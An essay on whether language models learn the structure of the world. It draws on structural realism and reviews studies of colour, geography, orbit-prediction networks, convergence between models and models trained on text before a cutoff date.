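Russell relied on the principle that different percepts have different causes. In *Is Structural Realism Possible?*, Psillos (2001) calls arguments that start from experience in this way the "upward path" to structural realism. Votsis (2005) sets out Psillos's objection in *The Upward Path to Structural Realism*. It begins with the point that, on this principle, there are at least as many causes as percepts, but there may be many more. Similarly, if a thermometer that shows only whole degrees reads 20 in one room and 21 in another, the temperatures differ, but two rooms where it reads 20 could be at 19.6 and 20.4 degrees.

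To show that percepts and causes have the same structure, Russell would also need the converse, that different causes always produce different percepts. Together, the two principles pair percepts with causes one to one. Psillos thinks accepting the converse concedes too much to idealism, roughly the view that reality depends on the mind. A realist should allow that the world may have structure that never shows up in experience, and the converse rules this out in advance.

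Votsis replies that Russell did not need the converse and never accepted it, as his example of the distant man's frown shows. The structure of our percepts can match part of the world's structure while we fail to perceive the rest. Votsis also allows that perception sometimes malfunctions, so the match has to hold only most of the time. He reports that Psillos conceded the point in discussion, provided that structural realists treat an exact match as an ideal limit, but doubted whether Russell had seen it that way.

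Frigg and Votsis also defend a moderate version of the converse. If smiling and crying usually looked the same to us, we could not tell how other people's behaviour was changing. This example supports the converse only for differences that matter to us.

Counting alone can't establish relations, however, because every percept could have its own cause while the causes were related quite differently. Votsis gets the relations from Russell's second principle, that relations among percepts mirror relations among their causes, but admits that Russell is not clear about why we should accept it. *Reconstructing the upward path to structural realism* argues that nobody can defend Russell's route conclusively without experimental evidence linking the structure of perceptions to the structure of their causes. Such evidence is easier to get for a language model than for ourselves, because researchers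 can examine both the model and the things people wrote about.

### The same principles with text in place of percepts

If we replace percepts with texts, Russell's first principle becomes "different texts, different facts". This is false, because "Paris is the capital of France" and "the French capital is Paris" are different texts about the same fact. We could rescue the principle by counting the writer among a text's causes, since something must explain why two people worded the fact differently. But then the difference between the texts is evidence about the writers, not about Paris.

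A system that had learned the structure of the facts would give the same answer to two wordings of the same question. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It chose the ball on the box every time, which they consider correct. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it chose the cube on the sphere eight times out of ten. GPT-4 is an old model and one pair of questions proves little, but the example shows how a system's answers could depend on the wording rather than the facts.

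The converse, "different facts, different texts", is also false. Nobody has recorded how many leaves most trees have. Even when people describe something, they have fewer words than there are differences. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) uses a survey in which 51 people each gave one-word names to 330 colour samples. The participants produced 122 different words, only 18 of which were common enough for the main analysis.

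Text is therefore a worse guide to the world's structure than Russell's percepts. Both leave out some of the world's differences, but if Russell's first principle is right, every difference between percepts corresponds to a difference in the world, whereas text contains some differences that the facts do not have. We therefore cannot assume that the structure of text matches even part of the world's.

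A version of the mirroring principle could still hold for averages. One odd choice of words makes little difference among billions of sentences, and a pattern in how people use words might mirror a pattern in the things. The condition that Karkada and colleagues give for the circle of months also works for places. If how often people mention two places together, compared with chance, depends only on the distance between them, a simple model that learns only from such counts will arrange the places so that a linear formula can recover their coordinates. But if people often mention London with Sydney because of a shared language and history, the model will place the two cities closer together than they are, and its map will partly reflect those ties.

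For text, then, mirroring is something to measure in one subject after another. Søgaard's reason for expecting it, which Ramidi and Scharp quote, is that words used together tend to refer to things that "in our experience, occur together". There are two steps here, from the world to people's experience and from their experience to what they write, and either can introduce distortions. (Apart from the results of the named studies, the comparison between percepts and text is an inference.)

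### Colour

Researchers have studied colour most closely, usually by comparing models with CIELAB, a system that gives each colour three coordinates, for lightness, red against green, and blue against yellow. Its designers chose the coordinates so that the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. A model that matches CIELAB therefore matches human colour vision rather than the physical properties of light.

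By wavelength, the colours of the rainbow lie along a line from red to violet, but to people violet looks fairly close to red, and the hues form a circle. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models also arrange hues in a circle. Abdou and colleagues found that in the language model BERT, the nearest neighbours of "violet" included "pink" and "orange", as they do in the perceptual colour space CIELAB. On this point the models reflect the structure of the describers' colour vision rather than the order of the wavelengths.

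The results for colour-blind people point the same way. Kawakita and colleagues also compared GPT-4's ratings of colour similarity with those of people who have red-green colour blindness. The correlation was 0.67, but the matching without labels that had worked for people with typical vision failed. It got only 1.08 per cent of colours right, which is no better than chance. Both groups live among the same surfaces and the same light. GPT-4's ratings have the structure that most of its describers see, although GPT-4 may also have learned some of this from images. (The reading of both results as evidence about describers is an inference.)

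Abdou and colleagues carried out the best-known early study of text-only models. They put the 18 common colour words into simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and recorded the activations of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. For each model, they ranked all pairs of colours by similarity, once using its activations and once using CIELAB. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. BERT's best layer scored 0.24, which means that its ranking and CIELAB's put two randomly chosen pairs in the same order about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

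An older method called fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it, scored 0.23. In a second test, which fitted a linear formula to predict CIELAB coordinates from activations, the language models did slightly better than fastText. Yildirim and Paul find these results underwhelming, since colour space has a simple shape and people presumably write about colour a lot.

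In the study, the model's arrangement of colours departs from colour space where people's use of colour words does. The match was closer for warm colours such as red and yellow than for cool ones such as blue and green. Abdou and colleagues connect this with an earlier finding that people in many languages communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the objects they care about tend to be warm-coloured and the background tends to be cool. The match was also worse for words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death".

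Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested behaviour instead of activations. They showed GPT-2 and GPT-3 a few colour names, each paired with a code for its amounts of red, green and blue. In one test, the examples were the main colours and several shades of red, and the models had to name other colours, such as navy blue, from their codes. GPT-3 could have memorised such codes from the web, so the researchers repeated the test after rotating the whole colour space, which gave each name a wrong code but kept the distances between colours. In a third version, they shuffled the names at random.

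| Colours named correctly | True codes | Rotated codes | Shuffled codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-2 model (1.5 billion parameters) | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 23% | 21% | 11% |

GPT-3 did almost as well with the rotated codes as with the true ones, so it was using the relations between colours, not just recalling codes it had read. It did much worse when the researchers destroyed the relations. Even with the relations intact, its accuracy was low under generous scoring, which counted "red" as a correct answer for "deep tuscan red".

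In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) compared models' representations of colour in different languages with each other and with CIELAB, a colour space based on human perception. They gave thousands of colour descriptions in ten languages to five text-only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their measure of the match is 1 when two patterns of similarity among colours are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. In samples of 122 English descriptions, the match with CIELAB peaked, on average, at 0.20 to 0.26 in the first few layers and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 in the last layer. The match between languages was much higher, at 0.60 to 0.71 before the first layer and 0.29 to 0.56 at the end. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models have learned how languages organise colour more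 than how people perceive it.

This favours the describers over the world, and even their words over their eyesight. But some of the agreement between languages may be shallower than it looks. It was highest before the models had processed the words in context, and Loyola and colleagues attribute it partly to pieces of words that languages share. One of the Portuguese colour names in their data, for example, is "navy". (That this weakens the conclusion is an inference.)

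The low match with CIELAB also depends on how people described the colours. The peak was between 0.31 and 0.41 for English descriptions that contained a basic colour word, such as "bright red", but at most 0.10 for others, such as "dull teal". The researchers could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy from the activations of Mistral 7B, but that test only divides the colours into two halves, so a model could pass it while getting most of the finer distances wrong. These models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Abdou and colleagues found a closer match in larger versions of BERT, so today's much larger models may do better.

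### Places and dates

Places make a cleaner test than colours because a city's latitude does not depend on anybody's eyesight. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark published the best-known study in 2024. They gave Llama-2 models the names of places and historical figures, and fitted a linear formula from the activations to coordinates or dates. They scored the formula on names they had held back, using

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

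where y is the true value, ŷ the predicted value and ȳ the average. A perfect formula scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For places around the world the models reached 0.88 to 0.91, and Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that the models had learned more than superficial statistics.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis without a language model. He represented each of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures by averaging fixed lists of numbers for the words in its name, much as fastText does. These averages alone gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Places that share a name get the same average, so he also tried fixed lists for individual Wikipedia articles. These matched the language models Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death. Gatti et al. (2022),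 in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, had already pointed to evidence that some properties of maps can be recovered from how often words occur together.

Barenholtz also found that the language models' advantage lay mostly in putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or a century, every method ordered them poorly. A high R² can hide this. Suppose one country has cities at latitudes 40, 42 and 44, and another has cities at 60, 62 and 64. A formula that knows only the countries will guess 42 for the first three and 62 for the others. The errors, squared and added up, come to 16, compared with 616 for guessing the overall average of 52 each time. So R² is 1 − 16/616, or 0.97, although the formula has no idea which city in either country is furthest north. (The example is invented.)

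It is tempting to conclude that the models have learned words and not geography. But the fixed lists contain nothing except word statistics, and they predict latitude. That is good evidence that text mirrors the world to some extent, which is the step where Russell's principle most needed support. What the result undermines is the claim that the language model has built something beyond those statistics, such as a single map on which neighbouring towns are in their proper places. (This reading is an inference. Barenholtz's own conclusion is that a successful formula cannot show which of the two a model has.)

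The spelling of a name also gives clues to a place's location, since a town called Novosibirsk is unlikely to be in Peru. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reanalysed the same study and found that spelling accounts for half to two thirds of the R² for places in the world and in the United States. The activations still explained 63 to 77 per cent of what spelling left unexplained. For example, if spelling scores 0.6 out of 1, a formula that scores 0.9 has covered three quarters of the gap. For places within New York City, the scores were too low to distinguish a map of the city from clues in the names.

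For the dates of entertainment, such as films and songs, the activations accounted for at least 75 per cent of what was left. With the larger model, they accounted for 58 per cent for historical figures and 54 per cent for news headlines, but with the smaller one only 46 and 21 per cent. Most of the large-scale structure is therefore not just an effect of naming, although naming explains a good deal of the headline score.

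Longitude provides a small test of whether a model has learned the shape of the earth or only the numbers people use to describe it. Fiji is at about 178 degrees east and Samoa at about 172 degrees west. On a flat map with Greenwich in the middle they are at opposite edges, but on the globe they are only 10 degrees apart. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.931 in a test of longitude and suggests that the model may represent it as a loop. If so, the model is following the globe and not the convention. Its describers knew that the earth is round too, of course, and wrote about Fiji and Samoa as neighbours. (The example and the comparison with flat maps are inferences.)

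### Objects and sensations

Colours and coordinates are only a small part of what people know about things. Ramidi and Scharp describe a much broader comparison by Du and colleagues of 1,854 objects. People and models were given three objects at a time and chose the odd one out. Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million of these judgments, which could cover less than half a per cent of the about 1.06 billion possible sets of three. From the judgments, they worked out a score for each object on 66 dimensions.

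The dimensions for ChatGPT-3.5, which worked from text, and for Gemini Pro Vision, which also took images, were easy to interpret. Some reflected categories, such as being related to animals, and others reflected appearance, such as having a fine-grained pattern. They aligned strongly with the dimensions for people. But the standard in this study was human judgment, so the result could not have come out in favour of the world against the describers. If people and models both grouped whales with fish, the study would have counted it as agreement. (This criticism is an inference.)

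Earlier work found that text carries some kinds of feature better than others. According to Abdou and colleagues, Lucy and Gauthier reported in 2017 that word statistics captured perceptual features of things poorly compared with encyclopedic facts and categories. Weir and colleagues found a similar difference for language models in 2020. One plausible reason is that people have little need to tell each other what anyone can see. A writer is more likely to mention that a banana is green than that it is yellow, because the reader will assume yellow. A system that took the frequency of such remarks at face value would get the colour of bananas wrong. (The explanation by way of bananas is an inference.)

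Text can carry a good deal about sensation. Barenholtz reports a 2026 study in which Tagliabue and colleagues used the activations of 25 models to predict whether a sentence described pain. The sentences included "The knife slices into my finger" and, as a control, a frightening sentence about approaching footsteps. Barenholtz tried the same task with averages of fixed word lists. Given one pain sentence and one control, these averages scored the pain sentence higher 85 to 88 per cent of the time. People who have been hurt use a distinctive vocabulary, and a method with no experience of pain can use that vocabulary to sort most of the sentences.

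### What people blind from birth know about colour

People can also learn the structure of colour from description. Abdou and colleagues cite two studies in which people blind from birth showed a striking understanding of which colours people take to be similar (Saysani and colleagues, 2018) and of the colours of objects (Kim and colleagues, 2020). These findings count against a doubt that Abdou and colleagues trace back to at least Locke and Hume, about whether people born blind could have coherent knowledge of colours.

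Since no other sense detects colour, blind people must have learned the arrangement of colours largely from what sighted people say, together with their own reasoning. In this respect they are in the same position as a text-trained system, and they have learned the arrangement that sighted people see. If everyone who could see had red-green colour blindness, a blind person would have learned a different arrangement, and nothing in their own experience would correct it.

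Yet we don't usually say that a blind person who knows that red is closer to orange than to green knows only about the way people talk. We say that this person knows something about colours and learned it from others. So the fact that a structure came from describers does not by itself make it a structure of descriptions. The comparison has limits, because blind people hear others talk about objects they can hold in their hands, and they can ask questions. They also bring to colour a general idea of what it is for one thing to be more like another, which they have from sounds and textures. (The argument from blind people to text-trained systems is an inference.)

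### Where the world and the text come apart

The structure a language model learns may match the world only because it matches the text, as Williams warned. To tell the two matches apart, researchers need to test models on subjects that people are wrong about.

Suppose researchers measure three sets of distances between cities: those in the model's activations (M), the true ones (W), and those that ordinary writing about the cities would suggest (T). Let r_MW be the correlation between the first two sets, and so on. The match between the model and the world that remains after allowing for the text is the partial correlation

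r_MW·T = (r_MW − r_MT × r_WT) / √((1 − r_MT²)(1 − r_WT²))

If the model correlates at 0.80 with the world and 0.85 with the text, and the world and the text correlate at 0.90, this comes to 0.15. The corresponding figure for the text, after allowing for the world, is 0.50. So a correlation of 0.80 with the true distances, which would look impressive in a paper's abstract, could be due almost entirely to the text. (The test in this form is an inference, and the numbers are invented.)

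To test whether a model is tracking places or what people write about them, researchers need cases where people are wrong in a particular direction, because the two possibilities then predict different answers. Sparse writing doesn't provide such a test. If people have written a lot about French towns and very little about towns in Chad, a model's map of Chad will be less accurate in either case. But people also make directional errors, as when they guess that Montreal is further north than Paris. Similarly, Reno is slightly further west than Los Angeles, but people who go by the states put it to the east, because most of Nevada is east of most of California. Barenholtz's results suggest that models may make the same mistake, since he found that they mostly sorted places by country and ordered them poorly within each one.

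The colour studies come nearest to such a test. CIELAB stays the same however people use colour words, and the models departed from it more for cool colours and for words in fixed phrases. Abdou and colleagues also calculated how hard each colour would be for a listener to guess from its name. The harder it was, the worse the models did, though the correlation was weak, at 0.12 to 0.17. The models' accuracy therefore varied with how people describe colours. But the describers were not mistaken about the colours, so the studies do not show whether a model would reproduce such mistakes.

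A model that correctly put Reno to the west of Los Angeles would also have learned this from text, but it would have followed the surveyors who measured the longitude rather than the larger number of people who guess it.

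## Whether success and convergence support realism about a model's structure

Worrall trusted the structure of Fresnel's theory because the theory had predicted something new and its equations survived when another theory replaced it. Language models seem to offer both kinds of support. They predict text they have never processed, and models that different teams train separately often organise things in similar ways.

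### What counts as a new prediction

Worrall gives a theory no credit for facts that its authors wrote into it. *Introduction: Novel Predictions* (Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz, 2014) describes a later version of his account, about free parameters, the numbers that a theory leaves open until someone measures them. Suppose a theory says only that a trolley moves at a steady speed. If the trolley is at 3 metres after one second and 5 metres after two, the speed must be 2 metres per second. These two readings do not support the theory, because any two readings fit some steady speed, but a third reading of 7 metres after three seconds does.

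A language model has millions or billions of free parameters, and its training text fixes them all. By Worrall's standard, the model's accuracy on that text therefore does not support realism about its structure.

Developers also test models on text that they kept out of training. This is usually new text of a familiar type, such as one more weather report, whereas Worrall asks for a new type of phenomenon. Testing a model on events after its training ended has the same weakness, because reports of next year's floods will read much like reports of this year's. It is better to ask something that no text could have answered. Patel and Pavlick did this when they rotated the colour codes, and so did Qin and colleagues when they made up families whose members had random strings for names. GPT-3's low score on the rotated colours may be better evidence of structure than a high mark in a physics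 exam full of standard questions. (The application of Worrall's standard to models is an inference.)

Some philosophers think novelty is the wrong test. According to Votsis and colleagues, Deborah Mayo allows scientists to use the same data to build a hypothesis and to support it, as long as their method would probably not have produced such a good fit if the hypothesis were false. Votsis himself thinks how anyone arrived at a hypothesis is irrelevant. He asks instead whether its parts belong together, because if they don't, success in one part doesn't support the rest. He calls the relation between such parts "monstrous".

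We can usefully apply Mayo's condition to neural networks by asking whether training would have produced such good predictions even if the network had not learned the structure behind them. In at least one case, a network predicted that well without learning the structure.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the motion of planets. They chose this subject because astronomers could predict orbits well before they could explain them. Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force, in which m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them:

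F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens, which gave positions but no forces. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

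Vafa and colleagues then tested how well the network generalised from a small amount of data on a new task. They trained it further on the true forces at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system and had it predict the rest. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have done this well, but this network's predictions were poor.

They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. From five samples of the network's predictions, the program produced five different formulas. Two of them were:

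F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five formulas do not contain r, so under them the pull on a planet would not depend on its distance from the sun.

These results don't show that the network contains the five laws, because the program returns some formula even when the numbers follow no simple rule, and we would then expect a different formula for each sample. (This caution is an inference.) But the program can find Newton's law when it is there. It recovered the law from all five samples when the researchers used the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a collection of rules of thumb that don't generalise, and such a collection is monstrous in Votsis's terms.

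This is a direct counterexample to the inference from success to structure. The network predicts the orbits almost perfectly, yet it could not apply the law of force that produces them, even after training on examples of that law. Limiting the claim to structure does not help, since the law is itself structure. Training on millions of similar solar systems explains the network's success without a miracle.

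Worrall could reply that the test systems came from the same simulator as the training systems, so they were new cases of a familiar type. The forces were a new type, and the network failed on them. His demand for novelty therefore gives the right verdict here. But if he makes this reply, he also has to say that a language model's success on ordinary unseen text is no evidence that it has the structure of the world. (Worrall did not discuss the experiment, and the reply is an inference.)

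### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the failure on the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network began training with no information that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly recovered this order. A linear formula predicted the coordinates from the network's token representations with an R² of 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

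They trained new networks on ordinary numbers instead of tokens, and added small random errors to the positions so that the networks would learn to recover from their own mistakes. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. This matters because Newton's mechanics needs only two. If a planet was at r₀ and is now at r₁, its next position after an equal interval Δt is approximately

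r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ + a(r₁) Δt²

where a(r₁) is the acceleration due to the sun's pull. For example, take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the pull at that distance is also 1. In 0.2 units of time it moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). If it carried straight on, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). The pull moves it 0.040 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is where it really goes.

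A network that can use only two positions therefore has to work out the pull. A network that can use a hundred positions has an alternative, which is to fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues tested which quantities a linear formula could recover from each network's activations:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
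| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Networks can thus learn the force from orbits alone if they have no other way to predict them. But the networks given more past positions made better predictions, because an error in one position distorts an ellipse less when it is fitted to a hundred positions. Choosing the most successful network would therefore have meant choosing one that fitted Kepler's ellipses over one that had learned Newton's force.

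A structural realist can point out that planets do move in ellipses, so the successful network had learned a true structure, if not the deepest one. Votsis (2011), in *Structural Realism: Continuity and Its Limits*, calls a structure "operative" if it is responsible for a theory's success, and thinks we should believe only in operative structures. The ellipse was probably operative in the network with a hundred positions, and the force was probably operative in the network with two. But both networks predicted orbits, so the researchers had to look inside to find out which structure each one had.

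The repair also has a limit. In Liu and colleagues' simulations the sun always had the same mass, so the pull depended only on where the planet was. In the original experiment the masses of the stars varied by a factor of ten, and a network would have had to infer them from the motion. (The comparison with operative structures and this limit are inferences.)

### Positions on a line

Vafa and colleagues also built a much simpler world, in which a walker moves along a row of numbered positions. The walker starts at position 1 and at each step goes left, goes right or stays, but cannot step off either end. Both "right" and "right, right, left, stay" leave the walker at position 2. The networks received only the record of moves. With rows of five positions, the move to which each network gave the highest probability was always legal.

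To test whether the networks had learned the row, the researchers gave each position a 0 or a 1 at random, trained a network further on 100 examples, and checked its answers for other records of moves. They repeated this with 100 random assignments. A network that relies on position should give the same answer for any two records that end at the same position and often give different answers for records that end at different ones.

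The networks did well on rows of two positions, but their scores fell as the rows grew to five. On rows of five, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating records with the same end point alike and 0.68 for telling different end points apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same two measures.

The rules of the walk suggest why short rows were easier. In a row of three, every position allows a different set of moves, since the walker cannot go left from 1 or right from 3 and can go either way from 2. In a row of five, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks were more likely to run positions together when the legal moves were the same. A network must keep some track of where the walker is, or it would eventually predict a step off the end, but it need not use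 that information on a new task. Similarly, Detkov and Thomson's language models learned to get from child to parent but not back. (The explanation of the short rows is an inference.)

The researchers found the same pattern in Othello. When they trained a network further to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often produced a board that had some squares wrong but allowed exactly the right legal moves.

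### As much structure as the task needs

Yildirim and Paul suggested in 2023 that language models recover the structure of the world only in as much detail as their tasks justify. They distinguish instrumental knowledge, the ability to perform a wide range of tasks, from worldly knowledge, which requires a model of the objects and causes involved. A detailed model of the world takes a lot of computation to run, and a rough one is often enough. For example, a rough model can predict whether a liquid will flow left or right, but predicting its exact path requires a more detailed one. They expect training to balance the computation required against the needs of the most frequent tasks.

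The experiments with orbits and rows fit this suggestion well, and because they came two years after it, they count in its favour by Worrall's standard. However, anyone can say of a missing structure that the task did not need it. The suggestion can fail a test only if someone works out beforehand what the task requires. For a network with two positions, the formula for r₂ gives that requirement.

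If Yildirim and Paul are right, the failure with orbits may not extend to large language models, because their tasks demand much more. The training text of a large model includes physics textbooks and worked problems, and it is hard to continue many of these correctly without Newton's law. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained had only coordinates, and no task in its training called for a force. (This application is an inference.)

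*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that invasive adaptation of a network can corrupt the physics it has learned. If so, a network that predicts poorly after further training may still have learned the physics beforehand.

Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three leading models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the other values. They told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun but called the forces only "outcomes". Most of the results were poor, although all three models could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked. Stronger models have since replaced them and may well do better. But the test shows that a model able to write about a law can still fail to identify it in a list of numbers.

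### Whether better models agree

The nearest thing to theory change in language models is the replacement of one generation of models by the next. In one respect this is a better test than the history of physics. Physicists knew Fresnel's equations when they adopted Maxwell's theory, so they could have kept them out of habit. A new model usually starts from random weights and cannot simply keep the geometry of an old one. If separately trained models still arrive at the same geometry, there must be some reason for it. (The parallel is an inference.)

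In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. As Ramidi and Scharp report it, the hypothesis is that models become more alike as they improve, even if some learn from text and others from images, because they are all converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things, which Huh and colleagues compare to training data.

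Their mathematical argument treats the world as a series of events, each with exactly one counterpart in every medium, such as one word and one picture. It uses the ratio that Karkada and colleagues used for the months, which divides how often two things occur together by how often they would do so by chance. Suppose thunder and lightning each occur in 1 per cent of moments and occur together in 0.5 per cent. By chance they would occur together in only 0.01 per cent, so the ratio is 50. If every event had one word and one picture, the ratio would be 50 in both books and photographs. Some training methods make a model's geometry reproduce these ratios, so with enough data all models trained in these ways would end up with the same geometry, apart from a rotation.

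The assumption of exact counterparts is far too strong. Ramidi and Scharp point out that plenty of writing and many images do not record observations at all. Even when they do, writers leave out much that a photograph would show, such as the yellow of a banana, so the ratios will differ. (The last point is an inference.)

*Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence and the mathematics, but objects to the reference to Plato. The mathematics compares representations only by how they relate items to one another, and the models converge on a fact about which things occur together. Read this way, the result is much closer to structural realism than to Plato's view.

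*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the models converge to. Researchers also disagree about which kind of similarity is growing. One measure uses a set of captioned pictures and counts how many of each item's nearest neighbours are the same in a vision model and a language model. Other measures compare the similarities among all the items at once.

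Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because of their size. They corrected for this by shuffling the items to see what score mismatched pairs would get, and the convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared. Items still had the same neighbours across models, but not at the same distances. For example, two models might both place "wolf" and "fox" closest to "dog", while "fox" is twice as far from "dog" as "wolf" is in one model and five times as far in the other. Gröger and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared video with language. They propose to call the weaker claim, that models converge on neighbourhoods, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

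Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the wider convergence. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a good match, and two with 48 layers give 2,304. Shi and colleagues show that correcting this score can make the convergence disappear, so they regard the question as open.

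There is also a risk of making agreement too easy. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its defenders state which differences between models do not count. If one may apply any linear formula to one model before comparing it with another, a match can become almost trivial. Suppose each model represents 1,000 pictures as points in a space of 4,000 dimensions. Unless the points line up in some special way, a linear formula can carry one set exactly onto the other, even if the two models have nothing in common. This is Newman's objection again, with a formula in place of an arbitrary relation. Counting shared neighbours is safer, because two unrelated lists of ten neighbours from 1,000 pictures would share only about 1 per cent. (The example and the comparison with Newman are inferences.)

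### What the agreement may come from

Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share a geometry, but deny that this shows the models have reached the fundamental structure of reality. They take no position on whether the shared geometry is accurate. One of their examples is the word "dragon", which has similar neighbors across models even though dragons don't exist. It lies near "serpent" and "monster" in English, its Portuguese counterpart lies near the Portuguese words for those things, and pictures of dragons lie near pictures of serpents and monsters.

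Ramidi and Scharp suggest that agreement could also come from researchers' methods. Many methods standardise the lengths of the lists of numbers, or train models to pull matching items together and push others apart. They compare this to ZIP files, which have the same format whatever they contain. Agreement could also come from human bodies, since people built cameras to record the light they can see and microphones to record the sounds they can hear. Finally, all the data come from Earth, with its particular gravity, light and air, and an intelligent being from elsewhere might organise things differently.

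Even given the points about bodies and Earth, if models have converged on how things look and behave at a human scale on this planet, they have converged on the structure of part of the world. That is less than Huh and colleagues wanted to show, but it would be enough to support the narrower claim that a model has the structure of geography or kinship right.

Shared methods are more damaging, because the agreement might then reveal only the habits of the people who build models. It would help to find agreement in a field where human senses matter less. Imperial College London, in *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, reports that seven independently developed models of how atoms interact organise the surroundings of atoms in very similar ways, and that the common pattern preserves trends from the periodic table. Human eyesight can hardly explain that, but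 similar methods still might. Ramidi and Scharp propose training separate models on pictures and descriptions of a simulated world, whose structure the researchers would know exactly. (The assessment of the three explanations is an inference.)

### What survival proves in physics

Votsis, himself a structural realist, warns in *Structural Realism: Continuity and Its Limits* against inferring too much from the survival of structures in physics. He argues that a claim can survive without being true, as did the long-held belief that a moving object needs a constant push to keep it going. He links such beliefs to scientists' conservatism, particularly their liking for explanations modelled on human beings. True claims can also be lost. The idea that heat is the motion of particles appeared in antiquity, vanished, and came back in the sixteenth century.

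Votsis still regards survival as a reliable guide to approximate truth, but only because scientists tend to keep what does well in tests. If the same holds for models, their agreement is not a separate reason to trust the structure they share. Models could agree on a popular mistake because they learned it from the same writers. Agreement therefore counts as evidence only to the extent that the shared structure explains the models' success, and the example of the planets shows how hard it is to tell from success which structure is responsible. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly suggests that the Platonic hypothesis may need a more active, task-based analysis.

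Votsis, however, thinks that even partial survival of a structure is evidence of a real connection, because two structures chosen at random would rarely share any essential feature. He borrows an example from Michael Redhead, in which someone bends a circle into another closed curve. The curve still encloses an area and has no ends, but it no longer has a centre.

By this standard, agreement about neighbours without agreement about distances could be enough. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling even provides the comparison with chance that Votsis's argument needs. (The application of Votsis's argument to models is an inference.)

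### Models whose training text stops at a date

Today's models all learned from text written after physicists had dropped the ether. To find a counterpart to the change from Fresnel to Maxwell, researchers would need models from before and after a change of theory. Several teams have now trained models only on text from before a set date, though mostly for other reasons. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which describes a model called TypewriterLM, compares how well some of them predict text from before and after their dates. The measure is bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one letter and a lower figure means better prediction:

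| Model | Parameters | Text ends | Before that date | After that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 |

All of them do worse on later text, as expected if they had not trained on it. But the figures cannot rule out that some later writing was in the training data, for example in a modern preface to an old book. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, says that this decline should be compared with a control model's. It also excludes modern models merely trained further on old books, since they have already learned what came later.

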